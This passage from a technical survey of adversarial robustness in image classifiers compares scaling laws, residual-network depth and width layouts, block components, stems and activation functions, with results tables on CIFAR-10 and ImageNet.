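In the earlier best network, the shortage of data added almost twice as much loss as the shortage of parameters. Moving compute from model size to data raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. The other 2.1 points came with seven times as much compute, about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The formula predicts accuracy under the 40-step PGD attack, so its match with the AutoAttack results is about a point less close than it looks. Unlike the runs used to fit the formula, these runs also mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

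The largest run used 300 million distinct images and repeated some of them, for a total of 500 million, according to the paper's appendix. It went through two sets of 100 million one and a half times each, and through a third set of 100 million twice. Some accounts of the run give the first figure and others the second.

### Compute without new data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found much smaller returns to compute. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, varying the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used one million generated images. They divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each and fitted

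accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

with an R² of 0.76. On this curve, ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%, while the electricity bill grows almost in proportion to compute.

Debenedetti and colleagues never had more than about a million distinct images, so they used extra compute for larger networks, stronger training attacks or more passes over the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues also used it to train on new images. Debenedetti and colleagues' own results suggest that data explains the difference between the studies' findings, since their networks scaled better with generated images than without.

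Their accuracies were also low for their settings. They rebuilt a published recipe for WRN-70-16 and got 59.9%, while the original paper reported 63.6%. They checked the code and hyperparameters carefully but could not close the gap. This 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the three-point gain from the scaling law.

### The plateau near 90%

As N and D grow without limit, the predicted loss L approaches E′, which is 0.48 if the generated images have an FID of 0. The formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L converts this loss to a predicted plateau of 89.8%. With images as good as the best in the study, the same calculation gives about 84%.

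Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time, and about 700 million times the compute of their largest run. Under the formula, the optimal network for this budget would have two to three trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of images.

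The human figure comes from a small study. WRN-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and later the clean versions. They averaged 64% accuracy on the attacked images, about 25% lower than on the clean ones. Assuming they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

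An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four raters named its original class or one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer fit their labels. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had drawn recognizable features of another animal or object. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for humans to 96.5%.

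The close match between 89.8% and 90.5% is weaker support for the plateau than it seems. The attack targeted one network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them on more images, so 90.5% is an upper bound on human robustness. Images that fool a stronger network might confuse people more or less than these did. All three raters worked on the project and knew the dataset.

It is much better established that robust accuracy has some ceiling below 100%. The attacked images that people misread are direct evidence, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that classification under perturbation has an irreducible error larger than the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier on clean data.

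### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The height of the ceiling depends on the formula chosen. Bartoldson and colleagues list the losses that their three fitting methods predict at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the largest run, for images with an FID of 1.76. The method without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% accuracy), the formula above 0.61 (80%) and the more complex formula 0.63 (79%). The method without a floor predicts no plateau, so the plateau comes partly from the decision to include E′ in the formula. The two formulas with a floor also give different ceilings for perfect images, 90% and 87%. The conversion from loss to accuracy is an extrapolation too, since no network in the study came near a loss of 0.48.

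The fit excludes networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because they underfitted. Including them changes the constants only slightly. The fixed TRADES weight may matter more. Wu and colleagues found that the best weight increases with network width, so using 5 for every network may understate how well large networks can perform.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) includes a vision transformer in its CIFAR-10 comparison. The model, ViT-B/2, uses 2×2-pixel patches and has roughly 86 million parameters. Trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, it reached 71.3% robust accuracy, a result taken from a 2025 paper by Juntao Wu and others. WRN-70-16 reached 70.7% with the same data and epochs. For a wide residual network of the transformer's size, the formula of Bartoldson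 and colleagues predicts only 69.3%. The formula's constants therefore do not carry over unchanged to the transformer, though part of the difference may come from the optimizer, which also differed.

Huang and colleagues also improved the transformer without more parameters or images. They trained its internal features to be closer to those of the diffusion model that had generated the data. Robust accuracy rose to 72.0%, and training on CIFAR-10 took only about 4% longer. They doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If they are right, FID is at best an indirect measure of how much generated data helps, and a limit at FID 0 has little meaning.

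Scaling up brought a much larger gain on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained transformers of up to a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Their best network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Network size, data and type of supervision all changed at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. But the web images did add new real photographs, whereas the generators used for CIFAR-10 can only imitate a dataset of 50,000 images.

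Wang and colleagues also reduced the compute per image by training first on 112×112-pixel images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. For a smaller transformer, the low resolution cut compute in the first stage to a quarter and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the short second stage, accuracy fell to 39.3%.

Among the 2025 and 2026 results, some measure robustness so differently that they cannot test the law for image classifiers:

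- *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters across large pretrained vision models. It averaged over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than AutoAttack.
- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models. The compute needed to push attack success on a spam-detection task below 10% grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to size, so larger models needed a smaller share of it for defence. After training against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target.

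## Layout of depth and width, and the design of the residual block

The scaling law describes a network by its number of parameters. Two networks of the same size can still differ in how their parameters are divided among stages, the balance between depth and width, and the layers inside each block.

A block in the third stage of a wide residual network has four times as many channels as a block in the first, and so 16 times as many weights. Its feature maps have a sixteenth as many positions, so both blocks need the same compute. In WRN-34-10, the third stage holds about three quarters of the 46 million parameters but accounts for only about a third of the compute. Studies that fix the number of parameters can therefore reach different conclusions about the same layout than studies that fix the compute.

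### A smaller last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of each of WRN-34-10's three stages independently. They used 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, for a total of 125 networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with the min-max objective and 10-step PGD, then measured accuracy under 20-step PGD.

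Networks with more parameters were not reliably more robust. Some with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million differed from one another by up to 6 points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and 22 million parameters, while the standard layout of 5, 5 and 5 blocks ranked 45th. Because the ranking used the test images, the best network's lead is partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why the top five all had a short last stage.

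The team then changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the third raised it. Changing the width had much the same effect. A network with widening factors 10, 10 and 4 was about as robust as the best one in the depth grid and had only 17 million parameters. Shrinking the last stage further lowered robustness, and deleting it left the network 2 points below the standard WRN-34-10.

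Huang, Wang and colleagues kept the proportions 10:10:4 and scaled the whole network up and down:

| Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 55.4 |

With the layout held fixed, larger networks are more robust, but the gain almost stops after 17 million parameters. These runs used only the 50,000 real training images, so a shortage of data may explain the plateau.

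The largest network in the table, WRN-34-R, has about as many parameters as a standard WRN-34-12. WRN-34-R's AutoAttack accuracy was higher by 0.9 points after min-max training, 1.6 after TRADES and 0.6 when both networks had 500,000 extra images. In VGG-11, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, cutting the last stage to 40% of its width removed 37% of the parameters and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%.

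Their explanation uses the layer-by-layer bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the activation function never amplifies differences, each layer contributes its largest singular value (the most by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector). If a layer has h₀ inputs, h₁ outputs and independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, its largest singular value is on average at most (√h₀ + √h₁) · σ. For n layers this gives

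L(f) ≤ ∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

Each factor grows with width, and each extra layer adds another. Narrowing a layer's input and output to 40% of their original width multiplies its factor by √0.4, or about 0.63.

The bound does not explain why the last stage matters most, because narrowing any stage reduces its factors by the same proportion. It also assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, which is not true of a trained network. Huang, Wang and colleagues also divided the change in the network's output under a PGD perturbation by the size of the perturbation, and averaged this ratio over the test images. Narrowing the first stage lowered the ratio for the blocks in that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered the ratio for the whole network without improving robustness. When they narrowed the third stage, the ratio fell and fewer predictions changed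 under attack. They conjecture that the last stage has the largest effect because it is closest to the output. A very small network also had a low ratio, but it lost too much clean accuracy to benefit.

### Depth against width at equal compute

A larger search on CIFAR-10 had similar results. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 343 networks with 2 to 11 blocks in each stage and 512 networks with widening factors from 4 to 20 in each stage. They used TRADES and kept the rest of the network unchanged. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy, which varied widely among networks with the same compute. On average, the best networks had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1 across the stages. The worst had most of their blocks or channels in the last stage.

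They then kept the compute fixed and traded depth against width, using these proportions for the stages. Their measure of the balance is

r = ΣD / (ΣD + ΣW)

where ΣD is the total number of blocks and ΣW the sum of the three widening factors. As r rose from 0.3, so did robust accuracy, up to a peak near 0.7, after which it fell quickly. For WRN-70-16, r is 33/(33 + 48), or 0.41. The smallest network under the new rule, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors 5, 7 and 3, so r is 35/50, or 0.70. WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16 with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the compute.

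The value 0.7 is calculated by adding blocks to widening factors, so it applies only to wide residual networks. The preference for depth is consistent with the lack of correlation in the two grids, because adding blocks or channels there also changed the compute and the balance between stages, and a badly placed block can cancel the benefit of a larger network. Depth had a clear advantage only when the stage proportions and the compute were fixed.

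Huang, Lu and colleagues also retrained WRN-34-R with TRADES and measured its compute. It needs 19.1 billion FLOPs per image, twice as many as WRN-34-12, because its extra width is in the high-resolution stages. Under AutoAttack, it was 1.3 points more robust than WRN-34-12 but only 0.6 points more robust than WRN-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion FLOPs and has nearly twice as many parameters as WRN-34-R. About half of the reported advantage therefore came from the extra compute. WRN-A1 was about as robust as WRN-34-R with roughly a quarter of its parameters and compute.

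### ImageNet networks with a fixed number of parameters

Residual networks for ImageNet usually have four stages. ResNet-50, the common reference, has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks and 25.6 million parameters. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 variants and kept most of them near that size. To make so many runs feasible, they trained for 15 epochs with a one-step attack, and they compared the variants under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

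The best of 36 sampled depth layouts, all with ResNet-50's channel widths, had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages. It raised clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.4% and accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 33.3%. Removing two blocks from the last stage frees about 9 million parameters, enough for 13 more blocks in the earlier stages. Each added block needs about as much compute as a block in the last stage, so the new network has the same number of parameters but uses over 50% more compute.

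Their general rule is that the number of blocks should rise over the first three stages and then drop sharply. Networks with three stages did about as well as those with four but needed more compute, and networks with five or six did worse. In a smaller test, Huang, Wang and colleagues had narrowed the last stage of ResNet-50 to 40% of its width and widened the other stages to restore the parameter count, which gained 0.7 points under PGD.

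Peng and colleagues next kept the proportions of 5-8-13-1 and traded depth against width:

| Blocks per stage | Channels in the first stage | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD at 4/255 (%) | PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 768 | 54.3 | 29.1 | 11.8 |
| 2, 4, 7, 1 | 648 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 13.6 |
| 4, 6, 10, 1 | 576 | 57.1 | 32.3 | 14.5 |
| 5, 8, 13, 1 | 512 | 57.2 | 33.1 | 15.4 |
| 8, 12, 20, 2 | 424 | 57.7 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
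| 10, 16, 26, 2 | 376 | 61.4 | 27.2 | 5.7 |
| 20, 32, 52, 4 | 272 | 55.8 | 31.3 | 13.0 |

The network with 10, 16, 26 and 2 blocks overfitted to the one-step training attack, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. Its high clean accuracy and very low accuracy at 8/255 are typical of this collapse. A multi-step training attack might have avoided it, so this row is weak evidence about the best depth. The deepest network did not collapse but was still weaker than the one with 27 blocks, which suggests that adding depth eventually stops helping even without a collapse.

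In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed layout with a rule for any number of stages. For a network with n stages, Wᵢ channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage i and Dᵢ blocks in that stage, the width-depth ratio is

WD = 1/(n − 1) · (W₁/D₁ + W₂/D₂ + … + Wₙ₋₁/Dₙ₋₁)

The formula leaves out the last stage, which should be small anyway. In randomly sampled networks of 3 to 6 stages at the size of ResNet-50, both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose. Training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. Across attack budgets, the ratio ranges of the most robust 10% of networks overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5.

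ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in the 3×3 convolutions of its first three stages, which contain 3, 4 and 6 blocks. Dividing channels by blocks gives ratios of 21.3, 32 and 42.7, which average 32, far above the recommended range. The redesigned version has 36, 72 and 140 channels and 5, 8 and 13 blocks, followed by a single block with 270 channels. Its ratios are 7.2, 9 and 10.8, which average 9.0. The redesign raised accuracy under PGD from 30.6% to 33.9% with the same number of parameters.

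### How far the layout rules agree

Both balance measures can be calculated for the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The width-depth ratio was fitted on ImageNet, so the comparison tests whether the preference carries over to CIFAR-10.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | r (best near 0.7) | WD (best 7.5 to 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 48 |
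| WRN-34-R | 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 0.24 | 96 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 16, 16, 16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-82-8 | 13, 13, 13 | 8, 8, 8 | 0.62 | 15 |
| WRN-A1 | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | 0.70 | 11 |

Huang, Lu and colleagues designed WRN-A1 for CIFAR-10 by their own rule, and it falls inside the range that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet. Both teams favour networks much deeper and narrower than usual. All four studies also support a small last stage.

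WRN-34-R conflicts with both balance measures, since it is even wider than the network it improves on. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of their best depth and width layouts and found none better than narrowing the last stage alone. But the depth and width changes in those combinations mostly shrank the same stage, so they never tested trading width for depth in the first two stages at equal compute. Huang, Lu and colleagues later found their gain by making that trade.

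Comparing models with equal parameter counts, as both ImageNet studies did, favours layouts that move blocks into the early stages, because blocks there add few parameters but a lot of compute. The CIFAR-10 results at fixed FLOPs avoid this bias and still favour depth. They are more relevant to adversarial training, where compute limits the size of a run more often than memory for the weights does.

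Bartoldson and colleagues beat WRN-70-16 with WRN-82-8 and attributed the gain to a better balance between network size and data. WRN-82-8 is also much deeper relative to its width, so the layout may have contributed.

### Activation order and the bottleneck

The remaining design choices concern the layers within a block. The original residual networks use post-activation, where normalization and ReLU follow each convolution and the last ReLU acts after the block adds its residual to the input. Wide residual networks use pre-activation, where normalization and ReLU come before each convolution, so the sum passes to the next block unchanged.

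Huang, Lu and colleagues compared pre-activation and post-activation blocks in networks of different sizes. For the basic block, which wide residual networks use, pre-activation gave substantially higher robust accuracy. For the bottleneck block the order hardly mattered, though pre-activation helped slightly in large networks. They do not explain the difference.

A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution, and restores the original number with another 1×1 convolution. If the 3×3 convolution has c channels and the block's output has 4c, the block has 17c² weights, compared with 18c² for a basic block with c channels. Replacing basic blocks with bottleneck blocks therefore keeps the number of weights almost constant while adding a third layer to each block and carrying four times as many channels along the shortcut.

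The table gives results for networks with 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16, the dimensions of WRN-70-16. Each row adds one change to the row above. All the networks use pre-activation and need about 39 billion FLOPs. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes 40 steps and optimizes the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the incorrect classes.

| Block | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD (%) |
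|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 29.8 |
| Bottleneck | 265 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 32.1 |
| + grouped convolution | 265 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 31.6 |
| + hierarchical convolution | 262 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 33.5 |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 33.9 |

The bottleneck gained 0.7 points under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. In small networks the basic block was better.

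*RobArch* tested how much the 1×1 convolution should reduce the channels. At a fixed parameter count, accuracy under PGD was highest, about 30.5%, when the 3×3 convolution had a quarter or half as many channels as the block's output. It fell to 27.3% with twice as many channels as the output and to 25.3% with four times as many. Blocks that expand the channels in this way, called inverted bottlenecks, are common in small networks for phones. They never performed best in the CIFAR-10 tests of Huang, Lu and colleagues either.

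### Grouped and hierarchical convolutions

A grouped convolution splits the channels into g groups and convolves each one separately. This divides the number of weights by g, so the layer can have more channels without having more weights. Huang, Lu and colleagues report that using four groups gave consistent gains across network sizes. In the large network above, however, grouping made no difference to accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, raised it by 0.5 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack and lowered it under PGD on CIFAR-100. In the basic block, grouping lowered robustness.

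On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues widened the network to keep its size constant and gained 1.7 points with two groups. The gain fell to 1.1 with four groups, disappeared with eight and was 0.6 with sixteen. This irregular pattern suggests that run-to-run noise accounts for much of the smaller differences.

Hierarchical convolution also splits the channels into groups but connects them in a chain. The first group passes through unchanged. Every later group has its own 3×3 convolution, and from the third group on, the convolution also receives the output of the group before it. With eight groups, some of the signal passes through seven 3×3 convolutions within one block, and the block combines features from small and large neighbourhoods. This gave the largest single gain in the table, 2.0 points under PGD and 1.4 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with slightly fewer parameters. Huang, Lu and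 colleagues present the gain as an empirical finding. The result would fit their preference for depth, since the chain adds layers in sequence with almost no extra weights.

### Kernel size

A larger kernel lets each output value depend on a wider neighbourhood. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained networks with all 64 combinations of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 kernels across the three stages, and larger kernels did not generally improve robustness. They suspected that the 32×32 images were too small for large kernels to matter, so they enlarged them. Large kernels began to help at 128×128 pixels, but every network was less robust on the enlarged images than at the original size.

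On the much larger images of ImageNet, replacing the 3×3 kernels of ResNet-50 with 7×7 kernels raised accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 34.7%. It also tripled the number of parameters. Peng and colleagues then compared ways of spending the same additional parameters on an already improved network:

| Parameters (millions) | Change | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Starting network | 39.9 |
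| 46 | 5×5 kernels | 41.0 |
| 46 | More channels | 41.4 |
| 46 | More blocks | 42.1 |
| 104 | 46-million network with more blocks, 7×7 kernels | 40.7 |
| 104 | 46-million network with more blocks, more blocks again | 43.1 |
| 104 | 46-million network with more blocks, more channels | 43.8 |

Enlarging the kernels was the least effective way to add parameters at both sizes, and at 104 million parameters it made the network less robust than the 46-million-parameter network it was scaled up from. Adding depth worked best at first, but adding width worked best once the network was already deep.

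The proposed reason is that a larger neighbourhood lets the attacker influence each output value through more pixels, and that the extra capacity of a larger kernel hides this effect. A test with dilated convolutions, which spread the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel over a wider area without adding any, supports the idea. Dilation lowered accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 28.4%, and to 28.0% with a wider spread. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the networks may simply have been worse at recognizing images.

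### Squeeze-and-excitation

A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module rescales the channels of a block separately for each image. It works in three steps.

1. Average each of the c channels over all positions, which leaves c numbers.
2. Pass these through two small fully connected layers. The first reduces them to c/r values, where r is the reduction ratio, and the second returns c weights between 0 and 1.
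3. Multiply each channel by its weight.

The squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module usually raises accuracy in ordinary training. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a reduction ratio of r = 16, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points. Three other placements of the module also lowered accuracy under PGD. They suspected that SE suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly, so they added a shortcut around it. A channel x with weight w then becomes x + wx, which keeps its multiplier between 1 and 2, so no channel can be reduced to zero. This "residual SE" improved accuracy under PGD by 0.3 to 0.5 points and under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 0.5 to 1.0 points, depending on r.

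Peng and colleagues obtained the opposite result for the plain module on ImageNet. With r = 4 it raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.1, though it also added 2 million parameters. They attributed the conflict to the reduction ratio, and trained WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with six values of r:

| Reduction ratio r | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
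| No SE module | 83.8 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 87.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 49.1 |
| 8 | 86.5 | 49.1 |
| 16 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| 32 | 83.6 | 48.2 |
| 64 | 82.9 | 47.4 |

The sweep confirms that a strong reduction is harmful, but this does not explain the conflicting results, because the plain SE module still gains 0.5 points at r = 16, where Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a loss. Placement is also an unlikely explanation, since one of the variants that failed for them sat directly after the 3×3 convolution, as in the ImageNet networks. The two tests also differed in network size and training loss. The sweep used WRN-22-10, which has 27 million parameters, while Huang, Lu and colleagues trained a bottleneck network of 265 million parameters with TRADES. In both tests, SE changes the result on CIFAR-10 by no more than about a point, and the evidence for it comes mainly from ImageNet.

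### The stem

The stem is the part of the network before the first stage. In ResNet-50 it is a 7×7 convolution that halves the resolution, followed by a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the resolution again. Some recent convolutional networks instead use the "patchify" stem of vision transformers, a single convolution that splits the image into separate patches.

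Peng and colleagues tested changes to the stem of ResNet-50. The stride in the table is the distance between neighbouring patches, so patches overlap when the stride is smaller than the patch width.

| Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| 96 output channels instead of 64 | 57.3 | 32.1 |
| No max-pooling; the first block halves the resolution | 57.1 | 33.1 |
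| 2×2 patches, stride 2 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| 4×4 patches, stride 4 | 55.4 | 31.7 |
| 4×4 patches, stride 3 | 55.8 | 32.4 |
| 4×4 patches, stride 2 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| 4×4 patches, stride 1 | 56.7 | 33.2 |

Moving the second halving from the max-pooling layer into the first block gained 2.5 points without adding parameters. Adding 32 output channels gained 1.5 points and added about 10,000 parameters. The proposed explanation is that a gentler reduction and overlapping kernels preserve information that a coarse stem discards. The patch results fit this explanation, since robust accuracy rose steadily as the overlap grew.

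In *RobArch*, replacing the stem's 7×7 kernel with a 5×5 or 3×3 kernel reduced accuracy under PGD to below 1%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the one-step training attack, so the result is not evidence that small kernels harm robustness under multi-step training.

### The assembled models

Gains from separate changes do not add up. In *RobArch*, three changes to the width of ResNet-50 gained 0.8, 1.7 and 1.6 points under PGD on their own, but only 0.6 together. Peng and colleagues therefore added their changes to ResNet-50 one after another and measured accuracy under PGD at each step:

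| Change | Gain on plain ResNet-50 (points) | Gain when added in sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and width layout | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Stem: later halving / 96 channels | 2.5 / 1.5 | 1.0 |
| SE module, r = 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The four steps add 9.1 points in total, over a third of which comes from the change of activation function. After training with a multi-step attack, the robustified network, Ra ResNet-50, reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 35.0% for ResNet-50, and clean accuracy rose from 63.9% to 70.2%. The three final ImageNet networks in *Robust Principles* have the same AutoAttack accuracies as those in *RobArch*, so the two papers count as a single piece of evidence on this point.

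Huang, Lu and colleagues combined their layout rule with a bottleneck block that has pre-activation, grouped hierarchical convolutions and residual SE, and kept ReLU and batch normalization. The resulting RobustResNet family ranges from A1, with 19 million parameters, to A4, with 147 million. In the table, the short recipe is 100 epochs of TRADES, and the long one is 400 epochs with weight averaging and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Neither recipe uses extra data.

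| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | AutoAttack, short recipe (%) | AutoAttack, long recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 51.7 | 57.5 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 54.4 | 59.4 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 60.07 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 56.3 | 61.10 |

At equal compute, A4 leads WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points with the short recipe and by 1.0 with the long one. For the small pair, the lead shrinks from 2.8 to 1.9 points. The long-recipe comparison is also less well matched, because its WRN figures come from an earlier paper by another team. A one-point lead between two teams' training runs is unreliable, as the failed reproduction by Debenedetti and colleagues showed, but the halved parameter count is a more secure result.

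The gains of the Ra networks on CIFAR-10 also depend heavily on the recipe. Peng and colleagues trained each pair in the table in the same way:

| Network | Training | Plain network, AutoAttack (%) | Ra version, AutoAttack (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Min-max objective | 48.5 | 52.0 | 3.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.8 | 52.1 | 0.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.7 | 65.1 | 3.5 |
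| WRN-70-16 | Min-max objective | 50.2 | 52.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.0 | 66.3 | 1.3 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.4 |

Ra WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million images, ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the time. Under AutoAttack, it led the plain network by 38 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.38 points, less than half of what Bartoldson and colleagues later gained by moving compute from network size to data. Its lead under 20-step PGD was 1.4 points, so an evaluation with PGD alone would have made the new design's advantage look much larger.

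## Activation functions

Peng and colleagues made their ImageNet networks more robust by replacing ReLU with SiLU, but other teams lost robustness with the same change. The slope of the activation function matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training because adversarial training uses it both to generate the adversarial examples and to update the weights.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input u by a weight matrix W to get z = Wu, then outputs h = σ(z), where σ is the activation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The backward pass computes

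gradient for the weights = (σ′(z) ⊙ g) · uᵀ

gradient for the input = Wᵀ · (σ′(z) ⊙ g)

where ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. The optimizer updates the weights with the weight gradient. The attack follows the input gradient back through every layer to the pixels, ten times per batch in the usual setting. The slope σ′(z) is a factor in both, so an activation with an erratic slope can weaken both the attack and the weight updates.

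### Slopes near zero

In the table, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

| Activation | Formula | Slope | Slope at −0.01 | Slope at 0.01 | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | Unbounded |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | s(x) | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.25 |
| SiLU (or Swish) | x · s(x) | s(x) + x · s(x) · (1 − s(x)) | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
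| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x · φ(x) | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.80 |
| Parametric softplus, α = 10 | ln(1 + e¹⁰ˣ)/10 | s(10x) | 0.475 | 0.525 | 2.5 |

With ReLU, a change of 0.02 in a unit's input can switch its slope fully on or off. One attack step can do this to many units, and the gradient computed before the step is then a poor guide to the loss after it. This is worst for a one-step attack, which relies on a single gradient for the whole perturbation budget. The slopes of the other functions barely change over the same interval. (Some proposed defences instead use activations that jump, such as k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in a layer. A later section covers them.)

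### Smooth Adversarial Training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the activation function's slope separately from that of its shape. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. The forward pass always used ReLU. In the backward pass, they replaced ReLU's slope with that of parametric softplus when computing the attack, when updating the weights, or both. They measured accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack.

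| Smooth slope used for | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attack only | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight update only | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Smoother gradients in the attack raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy, as a stronger attack would. In a separate test, they made a one-step attack slightly stronger against an adversarially trained network, cutting its accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%. Smoother gradients in the weight update raised both robustness and clean accuracy, and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59.

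More computation was a less effective fix for ReLU's problem. Using two attack steps raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.6 points. Training for twice as many epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.8.

Xie and colleagues then used smooth functions in the forward pass too. Parametric softplus reached 38.7% accuracy under PGD. SiLU did best, with 42.3% under PGD and 69.7% on clean images. SiLU also gives non-zero outputs for negative inputs, unlike ReLU, which could have explained its gain. To rule this out, the team designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and equals x − ln(αx + 1)/α for positive ones, with a learned α for each layer. It reached 40.3% under PGD.

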